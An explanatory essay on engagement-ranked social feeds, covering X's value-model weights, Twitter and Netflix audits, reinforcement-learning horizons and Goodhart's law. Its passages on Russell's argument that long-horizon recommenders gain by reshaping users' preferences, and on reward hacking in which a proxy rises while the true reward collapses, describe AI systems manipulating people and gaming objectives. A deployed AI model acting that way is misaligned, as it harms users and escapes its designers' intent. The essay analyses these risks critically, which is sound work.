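# Recommender algorithms that optimise engagement: Goodhart's law, reinforcement learning and whether platforms can steer the persuasive side effects

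## How a feed is ranked, and the argument that it cannot be steered

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees on a website or app, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) each use one to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos in the app. These systems mostly favour items they predict will raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that large platforms select content mainly by engagement.

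Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the practical reason platforms chose engagement in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or even a healthier public debate, but engineers cannot work out from those goals which video to show one person at a given moment. Clicks and watch time are available within seconds for every item. The company therefore uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of what it wants.

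Critics go further and claim that feeds built this way push content, tastes and political beliefs in directions that nobody chose, and that the companies running them cannot easily correct this. The claim raises three questions: whether such effects exist, whether a company could correct them, and whether it has any reason to. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is unable to fix its feed or unwilling to.

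### From millions of posts to one list

No platform can run its best model over every post for every user, so ranking starts with candidate retrieval, a fast and rough stage that narrows the posts to a few hundred or a few thousand. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the "two-tower" model as the standard method. One neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, a second represents each post as a list of the same length, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

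In the notes to the code it released for its "For You" feed in May, X (2026) describes the next stage, in which a model reads a user's recent history and predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It estimates the probability of each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, clicking on it, lingering over it, reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. The company says it has removed every hand-built feature from the system, so engineers don't tell the model to favour photographs over text or friends over brands. The model learns such patterns from past behaviour.

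Then comes the value model, the formula that combines the predictions into one score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

People set the weights. Those that X published in August 2026, as Social Media Today reported them, include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Take three invented posts competing for one user's attention, with invented probabilities. (They are generous. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.)

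| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new kitchen | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| A stranger's guide to contesting a parking fine | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| A stranger's taunt at one party's voters | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.283 | 0.073 |

The taunt's score in the first case is 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.07 − 234 × 0.0005, or 0.283, which puts it at the top of the feed although the user is less likely to like it than either of the other posts. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 2 drops it to the bottom, though neither version has a rule about taunts. The cut would push down other posts that draw replies just as readily, such as a neighbour's request for a plumber.

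X has tried a narrower change. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through made with AI help, reads the August code as keeping the reply weight at 5 in general but raising it to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. If the friend with the kitchen qualifies, the photo scores 0.51 and ranks first, though the taunt still ranks above the parking guide.

The same walk-through shows that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. The formula contains no running total of likes or reports, so it doesn't support the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. That figure comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability needs a large weight to matter. After adding up the weighted predictions, X makes several adjustments, such as marking down repeated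 posts by one author and multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

The weights also change. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, a reply carried 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*; in the August 2026 weights, the ratio is five to one. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the company kept the formula outside the main code because it changed the numbers so often. He also warned that people can't tell from the code and weights alone how a feed affects its users, because that depends on how they respond.

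### The next click and the ones after it

The prediction stage uses supervised learning. Engineers give a model millions of records such as "this user saw this item and did or did not click", and training adjusts the model until its guesses match the records. A system built on such a model alone is myopic, meaning that it is credited only for the user's immediate response to each item, not for what the user does later.

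Reinforcement learning (RL) poses a different problem, and it has its own vocabulary. The *state* is the situation in which the system must choose, here whatever it has recorded about the user so far. The *action* is the item it shows. The *reward* is a number that arrives afterwards, say 1 for a click and 0 for none. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

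r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the present item matters. As γ approaches 1, the horizon, meaning how far into the future the reward reaches, stretches to sessions or weeks.

Suppose a system shows one video a day. A cookery clip has a 0.30 chance of a click today and leaves the chance at 0.30 on every later day. The first episode of a serial has only a 0.20 chance today, but it raises the chance to 0.40 on every later day. With γ = 0, the clip scores higher. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 3.0 for the clip and 3.8 for the serial. The serial scores higher at any γ above 0.5. That seems sensible, and it is why engineers find RL attractive. But the arithmetic is the same if the serial is replaced with a conspiracy video that leaves viewers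 keener on conspiracy videos.

A myopic system can also change people, since it shows them more of whatever they clicked on and then retrains on the resulting clicks. But its training does not reward it for changing them.

### Six premises

With these pieces in place, the argument against engagement-driven feeds runs as follows.

1. Engagement differs from what users want.
2. The harder a system optimises engagement, the wider that gap becomes.
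3. A system trained by RL over a long horizon can gain by changing its users' tastes or opinions, as well as by serving the ones they already have.
4. Creators see which posts spread, and make more like them.
5. Beliefs and tastes therefore move in ways that no user, creator or company chose.
6. The operator cannot correct this, because it can only swap one proxy for another.

The conclusion can still hold if some of these premises are false. Even if no platform used RL, a myopic ranker and creators competing for high scores might still shift content in a direction nobody intended. The mix of posts could also have got worse even if feeds don't change political beliefs. The last premise is the strongest claim, since it covers every correction an operator might try, and the reason given for it doesn't prove it. A survey of what users valued last week is also a proxy, but it may be much closer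 to what they want than clicks are. To support the premise, a critic has to show that each replacement fails about as badly as the one before.

The best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on keeping AI systems under human control. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as quoted in Computing's *Social media*, he said in RL terms that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its reward. This mechanism requires a long horizon, because a model trained only on today's click gets no extra reward for making a viewer more predictable next month. *Is there evidence that recommender systems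 are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Russell's claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it.

The AI safety researchers Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took up the idea with Russell, studying recommenders that shift users' preferences. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, they also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that stay closer to the course a user's tastes would naturally take. People can therefore accept that recommenders can gain by changing users without concluding that operators are helpless.

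Critics question different premises of the argument. There is a good deal of agreement on the first. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) traces users' regret about time spent online to the assumption that behaviour reveals what people want. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, is more positive. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, he says that he likes recommendation algorithms and that personalisation is often highly beneficial, and he worries only about systems that exploit people's ignorance or biases. De Pasquale and colleagues consider reinforcement learning largely experimental in recommenders and not yet widely deployed. If that is correct, Russell's mechanism would apply to few current systems.

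Researchers disagree most openly about the premise about beliefs. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) calls the evidence for the first three mixed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one made their opinions more conservative, whereas earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

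WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes outside researchers working with Meta employees on an experimental Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. This counts against the claim that operators cannot steer their feeds. CHAI's *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), from the Berkeley centre where Stray works, still expects engagement optimisation to continue. Both can be right, because a company may be able to rank by something else and choose not to.

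### What steering requires

Steering a recommender means deliberately changing the system to reduce a specific side effect and keep it low. To do this, an operator must be able to measure the effect, change something that reduces it, and stop it from rising again after users, creators and the retrained model have adjusted.

Narayanan explains why a feed's effects are hard to measure. Platforms judge a change by an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. This works well for effects that show within days, but slower effects need long tests, which companies seldom run. Facebook did run one on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to society is even harder to measure. If a feed damages an election, it damages it for the control group too, so the test shows no difference.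 A company could instead change the feed for whole towns or countries and compare those, so Narayanan goes too far in calling such harm impossible to measure even in theory. The answer would be cruder, because there would be fewer units to compare and effects would often spread between them.

Narayanan argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. In 2010 Facebook's staff set by hand how much weight a photo got relative to text. Machine learning later took over such judgements, leaving engineers fewer settings to adjust. His main example is "meaningful social interactions", the value model that Facebook introduced in 2018 to favour friends and family over media and brands. It weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and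 in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. But the weight on comments stayed high, and divisive posts attract comments, so Narayanan suspects that this change backfired too. He grants that nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

Facebook had another way to steer its feed, and how it used it complicates his case. In early 2021 the company trained models to recognise posts that users in surveys had called "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The company could measure something close to what it cared about and could change it. Its decision to hold back reflects its incentives more than a lack of control.

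A single before-and-after comparison cannot show that a platform can keep an effect down. De Pasquale and colleagues analyse recommenders with the mathematics that engineers use for thermostats and aircraft. They warn that a one-time correction may fail in a closed loop, because the feedback that produced a disparity continues and can bring it back.

X's extra weight on replies to friends is a test in progress. Responding in August 2026 to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the model which predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, posts written to provoke. He said that a boost for friends' posts the month before had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave the boost as "15x", but JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to a weight of 5, a fourfold rise. 404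 Media's report gives no data behind the claimed drop. If the figure is anywhere near right, the change worked, but people who write ragebait have had only a month to find other ways to rank highly.

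## Whether engagement measures what users want

Suppose a man opens a video app at eleven at night and watches clips of street fights until midnight. The app records the hour of watch time as engagement. If it asks whether he wants more clips like these, his answer is a stated preference. The next morning he may regret the hour or consider it a harmless way to unwind, which is his satisfaction on reflection. The hour improved his welfare only if it left him better off than the sleep he would otherwise have had. Critics who say that engagement differs from what users want may mean that it differs from stated preference, satisfaction on reflection or welfare.

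Welfare is the hardest to measure because it involves a comparison with something that didn't happen. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) define the welfare of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and ask whether the person would have done better choosing without the recommendation. Someone who drives across town to a highly rated restaurant may wish they had gone to a café nearby. Nobody can observe the evening they would have had at the café, so Uğurel and Yabe tested their method on simulated travellers.

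Most researchers ask people what they want instead, and the answers depend on which question they ask. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained one recommender on each set of ratings. They then ran an experiment in which 6,488 new participants each received a single article, chosen either by one of the two recommenders or at random.

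The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. Of those offered the article that matched their actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the article that matched their ideals. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On seven-point scales, people enjoyed the "actual" article more (4.02 against 3.52) but felt better off after the "ideal" one (3.91 against 3.20). They also thought the "ideal" article was a better use of their time and would have paid about 19% more per month for the service that recommended it.

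The ideal recommender was more likely to pick personal-finance tips, and the other a paternity scandal. People who have just read about pensions may feel they ought to say they are better off, which could explain some of the difference. The enjoyment was also real, and critics of engagement have to explain why it should count for less. Both recommenders did better than random selection on every measure.

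### When more watching means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a model of this conflict in which the platform aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which weighs the session against other uses of the time. If the impulsive self wants the next item, the user views it. The reflective self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self loses interest. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how sessions tend to go.

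A pared-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. A feed offers N good clips, each a minute long and worth v to the reflective self. A minute spent elsewhere is worth w. When the good clips run out, the reflective self would like to leave, but after every clip there is a probability p that the impulsive self takes another. The average number of extra clips is p/(1 − p), so

minutes watched = N + p/(1 − p)

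value to the reflective self = N(v − w) − w × p/(1 − p)

With 10 good clips, v = 3 and w = 1, the results are as follows.

| Pull of the next clip (p) | Extra clips | Minutes watched | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 24, if the user opened the app | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, viewing time nearly triples and almost all the value disappears. In the last row, a session would leave the reflective self worse off, so the user stays away. An operator that raised p step by step and checked minutes watched each time would have seen them rise at every step until the last.

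Engagement can also rise because the feed gets better. If p stays at 0.5 and the number of good clips goes from 10 to 18, the user again watches for 19 minutes, but the value is 35 instead of 11. The operator logs 19 minutes in both cases. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that the effect of maximising engagement depends on the content available. Users gain if the items that lengthen sessions are mostly good ones and lose if those items are mostly hard to stop watching.

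The model assumes that only the reflective self's preferences count, so the value column leaves out the impulsive self's pleasure. Anyone who thinks idle enjoyment counts would give the extra clips some value. If a minute spent on them were worth as much as a minute elsewhere, the user would lose nothing by overstaying.

Engagement can differ from what users want even when users have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar study users who choose the best item offered or do something else. A click then shows that the user preferred an item to the alternative, but not by how much. Suppose a platform has two slots to fill. Popular comedies are worth 2 to everyone, a documentary about lighthouses is worth 10 to one user in ten and nothing to the rest, and doing something else is worth 1. If the platform offers two comedies, everyone watches one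 and the average value is 2. If it replaces one comedy with the documentary, everyone still watches something, but the average value rises to 2.8.

A ranker that scores each item by its own chance of a click would never make that swap, since nine users in ten ignore the documentary. Besbes and his co-authors propose showing new users a mixture of popular and niche items and learning from what they pick. In their model, a platform that plans far enough ahead gives up very little engagement by doing this. The loss to users here comes from a crude measure, and the operator could reverse much of it this way.

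### What the audits of Twitter and X found

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on Twitter's feed between 11 and 27 February 2023, shortly before the company published its ranking formula. They recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets chosen by the engagement ranking. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order.

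Comparing the two lists largely controls for the user's choice of whom to follow, since the second list reflects only that choice. The control is incomplete because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a standard measure of how spread out scores are. If the scores form a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

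| Engagement ranking compared with chronological order | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
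| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and her co-authors had predicted that the engagement ranking would leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests whether its rankings bring users back. But people felt more of every emotion, including anger. In internal tests that Milli and colleagues cite, Twitter had found that people spent longer on the site with the engagement ranking than with chronological order. Yet users wanted the tweets it showed them hardly any more than those in chronological order, and they wanted its political tweets less.

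The researchers then tried ranking each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answer to the last question in the table (yes, indifferent or no) and keeping the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new selection had fewer insults aimed at the reader's own side and about as many aimed at the other side. After reading it, people's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking.

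The researchers avoided much of this problem by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. Hostility then fell sharply without any extra exposure to the reader's own side. They note that they had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce among these. They also used each user's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for posts the user hadn't yet seen.

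A second audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied a later version of the For You feed, from September and October 2024, with 715 American users. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values that posts expressed. Among posts from accounts the participants followed, the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

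The researchers compared these results with each person's own ranking of the 19 values. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X promoted from among those posts had a slightly negative correlation with people's own, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well established only for Democrats.

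Epstein and his co-authors didn't measure anger, although news coverage presented their study as being about it. 404 Media put "ragebait" in its headline, and Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) described feeds steered towards "outrage-inducing content". X gave the biggest lift to posts about following rules, security and tradition, and it held back posts about caring for others and protecting nature. A post praising tradition may anger a reader who ranks tradition last, or it may bore them. The most recent direct evidence of anger comes from the 2023 audit, which studied an older version of the ranking.

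Epstein and his co-authors favour the explanation that people argue with posts they dislike, and that X counts each reply as interest. In the study, likes and reposts correlated with people's values at 0.22 to 0.41 in both parties, and only replies were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The results for likes and reposts contradict Stanford's broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

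Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions. If that share holds for the 961 actions with value labels, the researchers had about 65 labelled replies, from at most 149 people. Their explanation is plausible because the 2023 formula gave replies so much weight, but they say it needs a causal test. The weights of August 2026 generally give replies less of an advantage over likes, so the result may not hold for the present feed.

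Several of the same researchers built a tool that lets people set sliders for the 19 values and re-ranks their feed to match. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the average rank correlation between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06, close to none. They conclude that current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values". That goes too far, because a feed sorted by football team or closeness of friendship would probably also show little correlation with one sorted by values, and its users might be happy with it.

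Epstein told 404 Media that ranking by values could produce "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match their outlook. He guessed that many people would also want variety, but said he had no data on this.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, an approach called revealed preference. One reason is that people give up some of their time when they click on something, whereas they can give any answer in a survey without giving anything up. Someone who says they want even-handed political reporting but never opens any may be giving the answer that sounds best. There is also an objection in principle to a company overruling people's choices for what it takes to be their own good, since the company is then deciding what they should like.

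Critics have sometimes blamed algorithms for choices that users made deliberately. For example, many people suspected that YouTube's recommender led viewers to extreme political channels. As Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites.

What people do in a feed is weaker evidence of what they want than what they buy in a shop. Revealed preference is most convincing when someone compares several options and pays for one. A person scrolling through a feed pays nothing and sees an item or two at a time, and on a video app the next clip may start by itself. If they linger over a car crash for ten seconds, the app records that time as interest.

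The case for engagement as a measure of what users want is stronger on Netflix, where people choose what to watch from a page of titles. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the viewing of two million American subscribers to estimate what personalisation adds. They checked the model against an experiment that varied which kinds of title Netflix recommended. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it used a list of the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

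They also asked why people watch the titles that Netflix recommends to them. About half of the difference in viewing (51%) was because those people were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% was because Netflix had picked people on whom a recommendation would have an unusually large effect, and only 7% came from the boost that any recommendation gives. This counts against the idea that people watch whatever is put in front of them, but it doesn't show that they were glad they watched.

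Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees at the time, decline to make precise claims about value to users. One difficulty is that subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so there are no prices from which to infer how much they value a film. Shops do have prices, and Uğurel and Yabe cite a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues which found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

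An experiment on Netflix comes closer to testing satisfaction. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. The second group watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more distinct titles. It also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs up.

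The average title people watched was no better. The share of viewings that reached half an hour fell slightly, as did the share of positive ratings. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees, suggest that the improved recommendations led people to start a few titles of marginal appeal that they would otherwise have skipped. They couldn't establish statistically whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than the ones they replaced. So subscribers found more titles they liked, and the ranking that raised engagement did not visibly fill their viewing with poor ones.

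Netflix differs from a social feed in ways that should narrow the gap between engagement and what users want. Its titles are long, and people rarely watch one in order to argue with it. A subscriber pays the same fee for one hour a month as for thirty, which gives the company more reason to care about retention (whether people come back). Aridor and his co-authors describe plays and ratings as proxies for long-term retention, which is Netflix's goal.

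Many defenders of engagement would choose retention as the better measure. People may click by reflex, but they are less likely to keep a subscription for a year that way. The two-selves model partly supports this view, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

But retention only records whether users come back, so it is good at detecting a feed that is worse than nothing but poor at distinguishing a good feed from a tolerable one. In the table of invented numbers, the user comes back whether a session is worth 20 or 1, so a platform could remove nearly all of the value before anyone left. People may also return out of habit, or because their friends post nowhere else.

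Surveys have weaknesses too. Milli's participants answered the same questions about some twenty tweets in a row, and her team can't rule out that tiredness affected the results. Milli asked whether people wanted to see tweets like the one shown, whereas Khambatta asked what they would ideally read, which encourages more high-minded answers. Even the same kind of question can produce opposite results. In a Facebook study that Milli's team discusses, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group, while on Twitter it tilted political content towards the reader's own side.

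Asking users about single posts may also miss what they care about. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of views. They also considered what other people ought to see. So a user who calls a post unwanted may be expressing an opinion about the public good as much as a personal taste.

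### How wide the gap is, and which way it runs

In 2023, tweets chosen by the engagement ranking matched what users said they wanted slightly better, on average, than tweets in chronological order. The advantage was 0.06 SD, enough to move a median tweet to about the 52nd percentile. The ranking did worse on political tweets, where its typical choice would sit at about the 43rd percentile of the chronological ones. The overall gain must therefore have come from better non-political tweets or from a different mix of political and non-political tweets.

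The gap looks larger when researchers set the two kinds of preference against each other. If the two groups in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues were of equal size, their figures imply that people who got the ideal article felt better off than the other group by about 0.37 SD and thought their time better spent by about 0.20 SD, but enjoyed the article less by about 0.26 SD. These numbers cover only people for whom the two recommenders disagreed, each of whom got a single article.

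The effect on the tone of the feed was larger than any of these. Twitter's ranking raised the anger in political tweets by 0.75 SD but lowered users' wish to see such tweets by only 0.18 SD. Many people evidently don't mind an angry feed much, or like one when the anger is directed at their opponents. The strongest objection to such a feed may therefore be its effect on other people and on public life, which giving each user what they ask for would not address.

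The gap between engagement and what people say they care about also depends on which behaviour the platform counts. In the 2024 data from X, alignment with Democrats' values was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. The value model combines such signals, and its weights determine how much each one shapes the feed.

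## Goodhart's law and what it predicts for a ranking target

On Twitter in 2023, engagement was a poor measure of what users wanted, although the two were still positively related. Critics predict that the measure gets worse the harder a platform optimises for it. They base this on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once it becomes a target.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned in a discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", is broader. Goodhart himself claimed that a relationship found in past data may not survive an attempt to exploit it. How much damage follows depends on why the relationship breaks down.

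### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. A post may get many clicks because it is good, because it has a teasing headline, or by luck. A ranker that picks the most-clicked posts therefore also selects for teasing headlines and luck.

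*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A post with thirty comments may have a better conversation than one with ten, but three thousand comments may well mean people are fighting. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in gales stronger than it was built for.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose informative videos tend to be long. A platform that promotes long videos will get longer ones, but padding a video doesn't make it more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same example for the length of AI-written answers. Autoplay is a more direct case because it can add viewing time without making any clip better.

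*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras in response. On a feed, creators can design posts to attract whatever the ranking formula rewards.

### A proxy that disappoints but still helps

Suppose that each post has a value to the user, V, and an amount of bait, E, which attracts clicks but is worth nothing. Engagement is V + E. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since value and bait vary equally, half of any engagement score comes from value on average:

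expected V, given an engagement score of s = s/2

A ranker that picks the post with the highest engagement out of 1,000 gets one with an engagement score of about 4.6 and an expected V of about 2.3. If it could rank by V directly, the expected V of its pick would be 3.2.

| Posts to choose from | Engagement of the winner | Its expected value | Value if ranked by V directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
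| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The critics' prediction holds here, because the value lost by using engagement more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. But the post the user gets also improves with each row down the table, and a post picked at random would have an expected value of 0.

This favourable result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme bait as rare as extreme value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. They call the law *weak* when over-optimising does nothing for the goal and *strong* when it harms the goal.

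Their results concern the limit of ever stronger optimisation, but a small change to the example shows why large errors matter. Suppose one post in a hundred is a fabricated story with 10 extra points of bait. About ten of the 1,000 posts are then fabricated, and the winner is almost always one of them. The ranker is in effect choosing the best of ten, so the winner's expected value drops from 2.3 to about 1.1. If fabricated stories are also worth 3 points less to readers than other posts, that value falls to −1.9, and users would be better off with a random post.

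### When creators respond

So far the posts already exist and the ranker only chooses among them. Now suppose that a creator has one unit of effort to divide between quality, q, and bait, b. The audience values only quality, and

engagement = q + 1.5b

The creator gets 1 point of engagement from pure quality, 1.25 from an even split and 1.5 from pure bait. If she wants the most engagement, she puts everything into bait and the audience gets nothing of value. Each extra tenth of a point of engagement reduces the quality the audience gets by two tenths of a point.

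Before creators began optimising for the formula, the platform's records might have shown engagement tracking quality perfectly. Suppose that all creators split their effort evenly, but some put in two units and others one. The harder workers' posts had twice the quality and twice the engagement. Once creators start optimising for the formula, that relationship breaks down, much as Goodhart warned. A larger sample of the old records would only have made an analyst more confident in the relationship.

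Pure bait is the best choice here because each unit of effort adds as much engagement as the last. If returns diminished, with engagement equal to √q + 1.5√b, the creator would do best by putting about 69% of their effort into bait. Real creators also have reputations and tastes, so few would make only bait.

### What the theorems assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study targets that leave out something people care about. In their example, the designers of a recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the target. Engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. All four compete for users' limited attention and screen space, so the model limits the sum of the squares of the four amounts to at most 100.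 Total utility is the sum of the four amounts.

The following table starts from invented values for a chronological feed. The assumptions are that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement quality equally and that no amount can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement quality (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Target | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
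| Part way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout, while total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed target that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below whatever level one names, under these conditions:

- More of any attribute is always better, but uses up some of the shared resource.
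- For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The optimiser pushes the target as far as it will go.

A feed only partly meets these conditions. Diversity can't fall any further once everyone sees the same thing, and a ranker choosing among existing posts can't raise its target without limit. In the table, the floor at zero limits the total loss to about 2 points. The theorem is a good reason to worry about whatever a target omits, but not to expect unlimited harm from a feed.

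An operator could also stop optimising at the second row and keep the gain, which machine-learning researchers call early stopping. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the target doesn't show when the true value is about to fall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to RL experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Stopping early also loses value when there is no collapse to avoid. In the earlier bell-curve example, a platform that considered only 100 posts instead of 1,000 would have given up half a point of value.

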